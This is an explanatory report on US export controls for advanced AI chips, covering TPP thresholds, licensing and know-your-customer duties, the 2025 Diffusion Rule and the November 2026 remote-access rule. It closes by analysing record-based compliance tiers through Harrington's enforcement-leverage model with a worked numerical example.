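# Tiered compliance in export controls on AI chips, and know-your-customer duties for chip sellers and cloud providers

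## How the United States controls AI chips, and who must comply

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. The United States applies such controls to the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly to keep China and other countries under a US arms embargo from gaining computing power for military and intelligence work. Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also covered rented computing power, so a data center abroad may now need US permission before it sells large amounts of computing time to a Chinese company.

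The duties of a chip seller, distributor or data center under these controls can depend on its country, its owners' country, the amount of computing power involved, how its customers use that power and, in some programs, its own past conduct. Parties that owe the same duties form a compliance tier. A tier with lighter duties saves reliable companies time and money, but it also gives unreliable companies a reason to pose as members, so it works only if someone checks who the customer really is.

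The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal with civilian goods that also have military uses, while the State Department handles weapons. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts.

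The most important route for AI chips is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if its maker used certain US technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment is the product of such technology. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading AI processors using US machines, so those processors are subject to the EAR even if they never enter the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it rewrote much else in November 2026.

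Whether an item "subject to the EAR" needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### Which chips: total processing performance

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips stand in entry 3A090, computers that contain them in 4A090, and other products that contain them, many servers included, in entries with the suffix ".z". The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

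TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, the figure National Law Review (2026) gives in a table of common chips. The formula includes bit length because chips can run faster on shorter numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The newer Nvidia B300 has a TPP of about 54,000.

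The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by using more small chips. For example, BIS controls a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters because its density is 6.

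The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. Regulators use the aggregate to measure how much computing power a customer can access, rather than what a single chip can do.

### Which movements: export, reexport, in-country transfer

An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move. If a firm in Malaysia sells a server to another firm there, that is a transfer. Keeping the server but putting it to a different kind of use can also be a transfer, and BIS relies on this part of the definition when it regulates data centers whose chips stay in place.

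Transit stops do not count as destinations. A server that passes through Singapore on its way to Vietnam is, legally, an export to Vietnam.

### Which countries and which owners

The EAR sort countries into Country Groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review counts 22 of them. For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it as if it were. The D:5 countries and Macau together are the restricted countries. Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS based on national security and missile technology, are broader and include countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

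Advanced chips require a license for destinations in these three groups, with exceptions for some close partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule now in force, extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. Recipients in those five countries whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.

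An ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain. It matters because a company can easily choose its address. If a company in Frankfurt belongs to a holding company in Hangzhou, a seller needs a license to send it advanced chips, just as it would for a delivery to Hangzhou. A seller must therefore find out both where the chips will be and who the buyer's ultimate parent is. The ultimate parent is often much harder to identify.

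### How BIS decides on an application

A license is BIS's authorization for a particular transaction. A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR to ship without an individual license if the shipment meets the stated conditions. An applicant for a license to export AI chips must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the aggregate TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order, so a company cannot easily get licenses for chips it has not yet sold.

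Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, through committees that Commerce chairs. If BIS plans to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons, then issues the denial after 45 days unless the applicant gives an answer that BIS accepts.

The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a particular reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to approve, and few commercial sales have one. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards with no presumption either way. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes the October 2023 scheme, in which sales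 to restricted countries faced a presumption of denial and most other sales that needed a license had a presumption of approval.

In January 2026, BIS moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that approval depends, among other things, on the Chinese recipient screening its own users so that forbidden parties cannot reach the chips remotely. The change covers chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory bandwidth, including the H100. But the rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips. An H100 shipped from the United States to a buyer in Shanghai can therefore have different odds of approval than an identical one shipped to the same buyer from Singapore.

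### What a seller "knows"

Some export rules apply regardless of what the seller knew. Morgan Lewis gives the example of the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that sellers need a license to supply. A company that ships to a listed firm without a license has broken the law even if it never checked the list. Most end-use rules, however, apply only when the seller has "knowledge" that a forbidden use will follow.

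"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* includes in it "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A salesman who notices that a customer's delivery address is a freight depot and decides not to ask about it may therefore be found to have known where the goods went. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog traces the standard to US anti-bribery law, which has used it since 1988 against companies that paid bribes through agents and asked no questions. It entered the EAR in 1996, but for a long time BIS made little use of it in penalty cases. According to Morgan Lewis, the first corporate penalty based on "reason to know" came in July 2025 and was $140 million.

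General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also applies to people who are not exporters. It bars anyone from financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A bank that lends against a shipment of servers could therefore break the rule if it knows of such a violation.

### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The practice comes from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that police could trace criminal money. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required them to verify the identity of people who open accounts, and from 2018 a Treasury rule also required them to identify the individuals who own a quarter or more of a corporate customer.

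The EAR include "Know Your Customer" guidance from BIS, but it works differently from the rules for banks. A bank that skips an identity check breaks a rule even if the customer is harmless, whereas a chip seller usually does not. If the chip buyer turns out not to be harmless, the missing check becomes evidence that the seller chose not to find out. The November 2026 rule brings chip sellers' duties closer to those of banks. Sellers to foreign data centers must expect BIS to ask for records of the data center's own customer checks. A data center's failure to supply enough information is a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead with the sale.

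### One server, from design to rental

Suppose a US company designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server, a distributor in Singapore sells the server to a data center in Malaysia, and the data center rents it to a software company.

The designer must classify the chip by calculating its TPP and density, and when it ships the chip itself, it must hold a license or have a valid reason for not needing one. The foundry and the company that packages the finished silicon cannot rely on the designer's word alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced logic chip they handle is a 3A090.a chip for data centers, and they must either rebut that presumption or treat the chip as controlled. BIS introduced this duty in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

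A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a larger machine. The server maker therefore faces the same rules as a chip seller when it ships to Singapore, and since November 2026 it has needed a license for that shipment unless the recipient qualifies for the exemption for US companies. The distributor's onward sale to Malaysia is a reexport. If the server maker's license does not cover that sale, the distributor needs its own, even if it has never done business in the United States. Both must ask who the Malaysian customer is, who owns it and, now, whom it serves. They must also tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later will require BIS authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

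Once the server is running, the data center's owner or operator is responsible for compliance. They must get a license if the data center starts to provide computing power above the limit in the November rule to companies from restricted countries, even though the original sale was lawful and the server has not moved.

A company that rents a server never receives a chip. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity was outside the EAR because it ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The license duty still falls on those who supply or hold the hardware. The renter mostly has to answer questions truthfully, though General Prohibition 10 covers "use" and could apply to a renter that knows of a violation. A server that stays in the United States has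 not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the new control does not reach computing power rented from US data centers.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The present system began with a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 7 October 2022. The rule controlled advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and some uses in supercomputers and chip factories (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition of a controlled chip. It added the density test, widened the list of countries, and introduced the license requirement for companies with a parent in a restricted country. These changes took effect on 17 November 2023.

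In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to chips. It also placed controls on model weights, the learned numbers in a trained AI model. BIS said the rule was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, and the rule's text remained in the regulations during that time.

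The Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as it applied to the most powerful chips, from its old section into the new worldwide license requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters began to ask whether the old one still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Because the old requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, sellers still need a license to supply a company in any foreign country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Data centers acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had, at least until further notice. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026)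 added that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS released the current rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It limits remote access, adds the five countries and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale reads this unusual credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Under Executive Order 14434, official texts now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", but the chips they describe are the same. Because this is an interim final rule, it has bound companies since the day it took effect, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and the details may change.

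## The grounds on which duties can differ: country, headquarters, size, use and record

Under the US chip rules, the same chip can carry very different duties depending on who buys it. The difference nearly always rests on one or more of five grounds. Country is where the chips will be. Headquarters is where the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its head office. Size is the amount of computing power, usually measured in TPP per customer, per site or per country. Use is what the recipient does with the chips. Record is the recipient's past conduct and the controls it can prove it has.

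Under rules based on country or headquarters, a company can change its standing by moving but not by behaving well. A Malaysian data center that has accounted for every chip it bought falls under the same country rule as one that has lost half of them. A compliance tier is record-based if a party enters or leaves it according to its own conduct and proven controls. A company builds a good record over time and can lose it.

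Size and use are harder to classify. The buyer chooses both with every order, so they are not fixed, but a small order is small even if the buyer is dishonest. Both are more useful for judging how much harm a sale could do than for judging how far a seller should trust the buyer.

Tiers based on fixed attributes are easy to administer. A seller can look up a country in seconds and can usually trace a parent company in days, but someone has to inspect a compliance record repeatedly. That probably explains why the chip rules have relied so heavily on country and headquarters.

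### Size, use and record as tests

A buyer can get around a size limit on each order by placing more orders, and a limit on each company by setting up more companies. Drafters therefore have to decide over what period to add up purchases and which affiliates or sites to count as one customer.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting duty based only on size, regardless of a company's compliance record. US companies would have reported every quarter if they trained, or planned to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or if they owned, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster threshold equaled roughly 100,000 H100s. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden. BIS had not made it final when President Trump revoked that order on 20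 January 2025, and it never became binding.

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing is an example of a tier based on use. It covers private companies that are outside the restricted countries, have no parent there, and receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products. A server maker can use it to receive chips for assembly, but not for training an AI model. BIS created the exception in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Users had to record how many controlled items entered and left each facility and update the count at least every six months. Without such records, BIS would probably not notice if chips meant for assembly went into a working data center. According to National Law Review, the exception remained after the November 2026 rewrite.

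The clearest legal model for basing duties on an exporter's record is the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021. It lets national authorities grant an exporter a global license, which covers many shipments to several customers or countries. The exporter must have an internal compliance program, meaning procedures for classifying goods, screening customers and stopping doubtful orders, unless the authority considers one unnecessary because of other information it holds. An EU-wide general authorization for sending software and technology within a corporate group carries a similar condition. The condition concerns an exporter's procedures more than its history, so a new exporter with good procedures can qualify. However, good procedures on paper do not guarantee that staff will refuse a large, doubtful order.

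### What a tier can change

Not needing a license is the most valuable benefit a tier can give, because it removes both the wait and the risk of refusal. A tier can also keep the license requirement but change the standard of review, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did in January for some chips bound for China.

Volume caps limit how much a tier's members can receive. Under an unusual cap in the January 2026 rule, a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to Pillsbury. A company that has shipped 100,000 units of a chip for US use can therefore send at most 50,000 to China and Macau, even if it could get licenses for more.

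Reporting frequency varies. The December 2025 version of BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* required reports twice a year on some sensitive exports and every quarter from foundries that made advanced chips for certain designers. Exporters of powerful computers to countries in Computer Tier 3 had to report each shipment by the end of the following month. That provision dates from 2006, so BIS was sorting computer buyers into tiers long before it controlled AI chips. Another provision, based on both country and size, required exporters to report unlicensed sales of more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to most close US partners, but not to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

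Finally, a tier can bring audits and tests. Under the 2025 design, data centers that wanted advance approval had to follow guidelines on customer vetting, documentation and auditing, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test chips bound for China, and a company headquartered in a restricted country may not control that laboratory. When one duty is lightened, another is often added, so a company that does not need a license may have to file monthly reports.

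### The AI Diffusion Rule as a tier design

The AI Diffusion Rule combined more of these grounds than any other BIS chip rule. Perkins Coie called its controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued. The rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips, or computers containing them, to any country, then relaxed that requirement by country group. BIS wanted to see where the chips went, and it cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

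The most favored group contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected their firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

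A buyer in a partner country needed no license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in partner countries. It had to certify, once, that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The seller had to send this certificate to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative purchases reached 253 million TPP, equivalent to nearly 16,000 H100s.

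BIS kept its existing strict controls, with a presumption of denial, for the restricted countries. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, fell into a middle group with limits on quantity.

In this middle group, a company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a license. The limit applied to computing power rather than the number of chips, so it allowed 1,699 H100s or just under 500 of the newer B300s. BIS considered this well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

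BIS tried to prevent buyers from splitting their orders. It counted purchases from all sellers together, excluded sales through distributors, and made each buyer certify that the new order would not take it over the limit. The seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days and notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But a seller cannot see its competitors' sales, so it had to rely on the buyer's certificate for the running total. BIS could add up the notices, though probably only after the chips had arrived.

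Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap. Each middle-group country could receive up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation, then refuse further applications. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States security assurances. A company could also apply for its own allowance as a validated end-user, a recipient that BIS approves in advance.

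The cap applied to each country as a whole. If a telecom company and a few cloud providers used up the allocation in 2025, a hospital network that ordered in 2027 would face refusal regardless of its own conduct. It could still buy a modest number of chips under the low-volume exception, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward the cap. The exception also spared small buyers the paperwork. However, many small purchases could together exceed the cap without any buyer needing a license.

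### The five countries and the exclusion for US companies

The November 2026 rule removed the three country groups, the exception for partner countries, the low-volume exception and the national caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the worldwide license requirement by extending the older country controls to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

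Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, explained the list in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He described the four Southeast Asian countries as major hubs for computing power that goes to China or is rented by Chinese AI laboratories. He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He called Brazil the outlier, although it has a large computing industry and weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business. He also noted that the rule leaves out other markets that may deserve attention.

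The license requirement treats the five countries alike even though their own controls differ. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* reports that Malaysia has required a permit for exports and transshipments of powerful US-origin AI chips since 14 July 2025. A commentary in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* rates Singapore's position as much stronger than that of Thailand, where reports had tied a Bangkok firm to alleged diversion. These differences can matter only when BIS reviews a license application. BIS decides case by case, considering the effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

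Tiers are assigned by country, but a government's conduct also matters. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. A Malaysian company benefits if Malaysia's government improves its controls, but the company cannot make that happen alone.

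The exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent replaces the license requirement with a reporting duty. The exporter must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A sale on Monday, 30 November 2026, for example, would have to be reported the next day.

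The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It must also include the product's name and stock number, its exact control-list entry, the TPP, the quantity and the date. The report gives BIS much of the information it would see in a license application, but after the sale instead of before. BIS warns on its website that the filing instructions may change.

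The exclusion does not depend on the American company's past compliance. A US company with several export violations can receive chips in Malaysia on the same terms as one with none, unless BIS has restricted it separately. The exporter must file reports to use the exclusion, so a seller that stops filing loses it and would need licenses. In the United Arab Emirates, BIS instead uses a list of named companies to determine who can receive chips without a license.

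### One thousand H100s, three buyers

Suppose a US seller has an order for 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000. The seller ships the chips directly to the buyer, and no company from a restricted country owns the buyer or will use them.

| Buyer | 2025 design (never enforced) | Law since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator with a Malaysian parent | No license under the low-volume exception; buyer's certificate and seller's notice to BIS | License required; case-by-case review |
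| US company's Malaysian subsidiary | No license under the low-volume exception; same certificate and notice | No license if the seller files monthly reports |
| German company with a German parent | No license under the partner exception; one-time certificate from the buyer | No license |

The German buyer's position changes little. Katten concludes that projects in places such as Europe may continue to buy US hardware for ordinary customers, though the seller must still ask about those customers. All three buyers are subject to the worldwide limit of 12 million TPP on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries, so none of them could rent out the whole order to a single Chinese company without a license.

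Under the 2025 design, the two Malaysian buyers would have had the same duties, because the size of the order mattered more than who owned the buyer. A second order of the same size in the same year would have raised each buyer's total to 31.7 million TPP, and both would have needed licenses. BIS would then have presumed approval for the US subsidiary whether or not Malaysia had room under its cap, but for the Malaysian operator only while there was room.

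Under current law, ownership matters even for small orders. The Malaysian operator would generally need a license for a single server, while its American-owned neighbor can order 10,000 chips without a license. Current law also has no national cap, so a Malaysian operator that BIS trusts could, in principle, receive more chips than the 2025 design allowed for the whole country.

The headquarters preference has also narrowed. If the German company placed the order for its own subsidiary in Malaysia, it would now need a license and face case-by-case review. The 2025 design gave companies from all 18 partner countries a presumption of approval for such orders above the low-volume limit. A German or Japanese cloud company competing in Malaysia against an American one is now at a disadvantage unrelated to its customers or its controls.

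### Is headquarters a fair proxy for trust?

The argument for a headquarters test starts with a parent company's control over its subsidiaries. The parent can appoint a subsidiary's managers, tell them whom to serve and move the subsidiary's equipment. The parent's home government can put pressure on it, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. Even honest managers at a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur may therefore be unable to refuse an instruction from a parent company in Hangzhou.

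Experience supports this argument. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) reports that Chinese firms outside China gained an opening to buy chips when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the May 2026 guidance closed that opening.

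The best argument for lighter duties on companies with a US parent is that the rules are easier to enforce against them. US authorities can subpoena the parent's records, fine it and prosecute its executives, but they have far less power over a private company in Jakarta. An American headquarters may therefore be a reasonable basis for lighter duties even if it is weak evidence of a company's honesty.

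However, regulators can't tell who a company's customers are from where it is headquartered. Mondaq describes a reported case in which a Chinese company's engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia and used American chips in data centers there to develop AI models. An American-owned data center could take on such a customer as easily as a Malaysian-owned one. BIS evidently recognizes this, because the exclusion for US companies does not exempt them from the limit on renting out computing power.

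A headquarters test can also miss the people who control a company. Investors can exert influence through minority stakes, loans or contracts, and a firm with Chinese backers can have its head office in Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the customer-check provisions of the November rule as requiring attention to control as well as ownership. Checking control catches some of these cases, but control is harder to establish than a registered address.

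Another objection is that trust was not the only reason for preferring American companies. In 2025 BIS argued that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead in AI. That is a reason to favor American companies even if they are no more reliable than German ones. Whatever its purpose, the exclusion of November 2026 also favors American companies by giving their cloud providers a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

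A parent in a restricted country is good evidence of risk, because the parent can direct what the subsidiary does. A parent in the United States is weaker evidence of safety, since the main danger in a data center comes from its customers. Having a U.S. parent justifies reports in place of licenses only if BIS reads the reports and follows up on suspicious ones. The headquarters test also does not identify reliable companies based elsewhere. A Malaysian operator with a perfect compliance record can cite that record in each license application, but it has had no standing tier to qualify for since BIS abolished validated status for data centers.

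## Whether a good record should earn lighter oversight

A reliable Malaysian operator has no standing tier with lighter oversight to join, but US environmental, workplace-safety and customs agencies have all run programs that ease the rules for companies with good records. Economists have worked out when such programs should succeed.

One argument for lighter oversight of companies with good records is that an agency has too few inspectors to watch everyone. Past conduct helps to predict future conduct, so inspectors lose little by visiting these companies less often. Another argument is that companies value lighter treatment, so they will behave well to earn and keep it.

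Inspectors are scarce. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) reports that in 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected or evaluated 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities under its rules. At that rate the EPA would need more than fifty years to visit each facility once, although state agencies also make visits. BIS has a similar problem, with few officers to check chips abroad.

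There is also some evidence that past conduct predicts future conduct. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that paper plants with violations of water-pollution or workplace-safety rules also complied less often with air-pollution rules. Some plants are probably managed better than others, and so comply better with different kinds of rules.

A clean record is weak evidence of compliance if inspections are rare. Suppose half of companies are honest and half break the rules every quarter. If inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting each company in any quarter, 43% of the rule-breakers will still have clean records after two years, and a company with a clean record will have only a 70% chance of being honest. If the chance of a visit is 40%, that figure rises to 98%. An agency therefore has to inspect quite often before it can rely on a clean record.

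It is harder to say whether companies will behave well to keep a valued status. That depends on what the status is worth, how likely inspectors are to catch a violation, and how much a company can gain by cheating.

### Harrington's two groups

In the 1980s, US environmental enforcement puzzled economists. Inspections were rare and fines were small, yet most companies seemed to comply. In the standard theory, a company complies only if complying costs less than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. A company facing a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected fine of $100, so it wouldn't spend $200 on a filter.

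The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). In his model, an agency sorts firms into a light group and a strict group, and it inspects the strict group more often and fines violators there more heavily. In each period, a firm either complies at cost c or violates. Inspections always show whether a firm complied.

If inspectors catch a firm in the light group breaking the rules, the agency moves it to the strict group. If they find a firm in the strict group complying, the agency returns it to the light group with probability u. Firms that inspectors don't visit stay in their group. Each firm chooses the plan with the lowest total cost over time, counting a cost in the next period as β times the same cost today, where β is a little less than 1.

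Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of inspection in the light and strict groups, and F₁ and F₂ the fines. Let V₁ and V₂ be the total future costs a firm expects if it starts in the light or the strict group. Light status is worth V₂ − V₁ to the firm.

A firm in the strict group that complies pays c today and has a chance p₂ × u of returning to the light group in the next period. If it violates, it pays an expected fine of p₂F₂ and stays where it is. It therefore complies if

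c ≤ p₂F₂ + β × p₂ × u × (V₂ − V₁)

In the light group, a violation brings an expected fine of p₁F₁ and a chance p₁ of a move to the strict group, so the firm complies if

c ≤ p₁F₁ + β × p₁ × (V₂ − V₁)

The last term in the strict-group condition explains the puzzle. A firm in the strict group may comply even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of complying, because compliance is its only way out of that group. Economists call this effect leverage.

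Leverage has much less effect in the light group. A firm that always complies never pays a fine, so both groups cost it the same and V₂ − V₁ is zero. Only the light group's own expected fine can then make it comply. Friesen (2001) proved a general version of this result in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Firms with compliance costs below p₁F₁ always comply, firms with very high costs never do, and those in between violate in the light group and comply in the strict one.

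### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a compliance cost of 10 per period and a β of 0.95. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 0.4 and the fine is 15, so the expected fine for a violating firm is 6. In the light group, the chance of inspection is 0.1 and there is no fine. If inspectors find a firm complying in the strict group, it returns to the light group with probability 0.5, so a complying firm's chance of returning in any period is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

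If the firm violates in the light group and complies in the strict one, its expected costs satisfy two equations:

V₁ = 0.95 × (0.9 × V₁ + 0.1 × V₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.95 × (0.2 × V₁ + 0.8 × V₂)

The solution is V₁ = 56.7 and V₂ = 86.6. The firm's other plans cost more:

| Firm's plan | Total cost if it starts in the light group | Total cost if it starts in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in the light group, comply in the strict group | 56.7 | 86.6 |
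| Violate in both groups | 78.6 | 120.0 |
| Comply in both groups | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Comply in the light group, violate in the strict group | 200.0 | 120.0 |

In the strict group, complying costs the firm 4 more per period than the expected fine, but it also brings a 0.2 chance of moving to the light group. That chance is worth 0.95 × 0.2 × 29.9 = 5.7, so the firm complies. In the light group, complying would cost 10 and avoid only a 0.1 chance of demotion. Avoiding that chance is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 29.9 = 2.8, so the firm violates.

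The firm would keep complying in the strict group as long as compliance cost no more than 13.9, which is more than twice the expected fine. At that limit, complying costs as much as paying fines forever, so V₂ − V₁ = 120 − 78.6 = 41.4, and the limit is 6 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 41.4 = 13.9.

On average, the firm spends ten periods in the light group for every five in the strict group, so it complies a third of the time. The agency makes 0.2 inspections per period. If it made the same number of inspections without sorting firms by record, the expected fine would be 0.2 × 15 = 3 and the firm would never comply. Sorting by record therefore helps an agency that wants less smoke over the years.

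### When one violation is too many

This result would be terrible for chip controls, because the firm in the example breaks the rules for as long as the agency trusts it. If a trusted distributor sends a container of servers to a Chinese military laboratory, the laboratory keeps them even if the distributor then behaves well for five periods.

Friesen drew the same conclusion in general terms. If the agency's goal is full compliance, sorting firms by record has no advantage over treating them all alike, because a move to the strict group is no threat to a firm that always complies. If the goal is partial compliance, she found that the two-group scheme with the fewest inspections moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the light group. That would be reckless for chips, since nobody would ever check a trusted buyer.

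The results look better if light oversight has benefits besides lowering the expected penalty for violations, which is its only benefit in Harrington's model. A chip company would value light oversight mainly because it could buy or sell without waiting for a license, which honest companies want as much as dishonest ones.

Suppose delays and lost sales also cost a firm d in each period it spends in the strict group. An honest firm that lands there pays d now and has a 0.8 chance of still being there in the next period, so light status is worth d ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or d ÷ 0.24. The firm will comply in the light group if 0.95 × 0.1 times that value is at least 10, which requires d to be at least about 25. A firm will therefore comply in both groups if the license wait costs it at least two and a half times as much as compliance does.

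Inspections still matter in the light group. If the agency cut them from one period in ten to one in fifty, d would have to be about 126. This is a good reason to drop the license wait for trusted companies but keep inspecting them. A tier without the wait or the inspections would depend on companies valuing their status very highly.

The example assumes that the firm saves the same 10 in every period, so it leaves out the temptation of a single large diversion. If a company caught diverting chips would lose 120 through fines and reduced status, and inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, its expected loss would be 12, and any diversion that earned more than that would be profitable. The agency can respond by raising the fine, inspecting more often or limiting how much a trusted company may receive between inspections. A limit on quantity seems the most practical, since it also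 reduces the harm if the agency has misjudged the company.

### Patient cheats, shell companies and large firms

A company that plans one big diversion can follow every rule until the agency trusts it, so its record would be accurate but would not help the agency foresee the diversion. Supporters of record-based tiers can reply that trading honestly for years to hide such a plan is expensive, and that an agency can raise a company's limits slowly so that it never has much more to gain from cheating than it has to lose.

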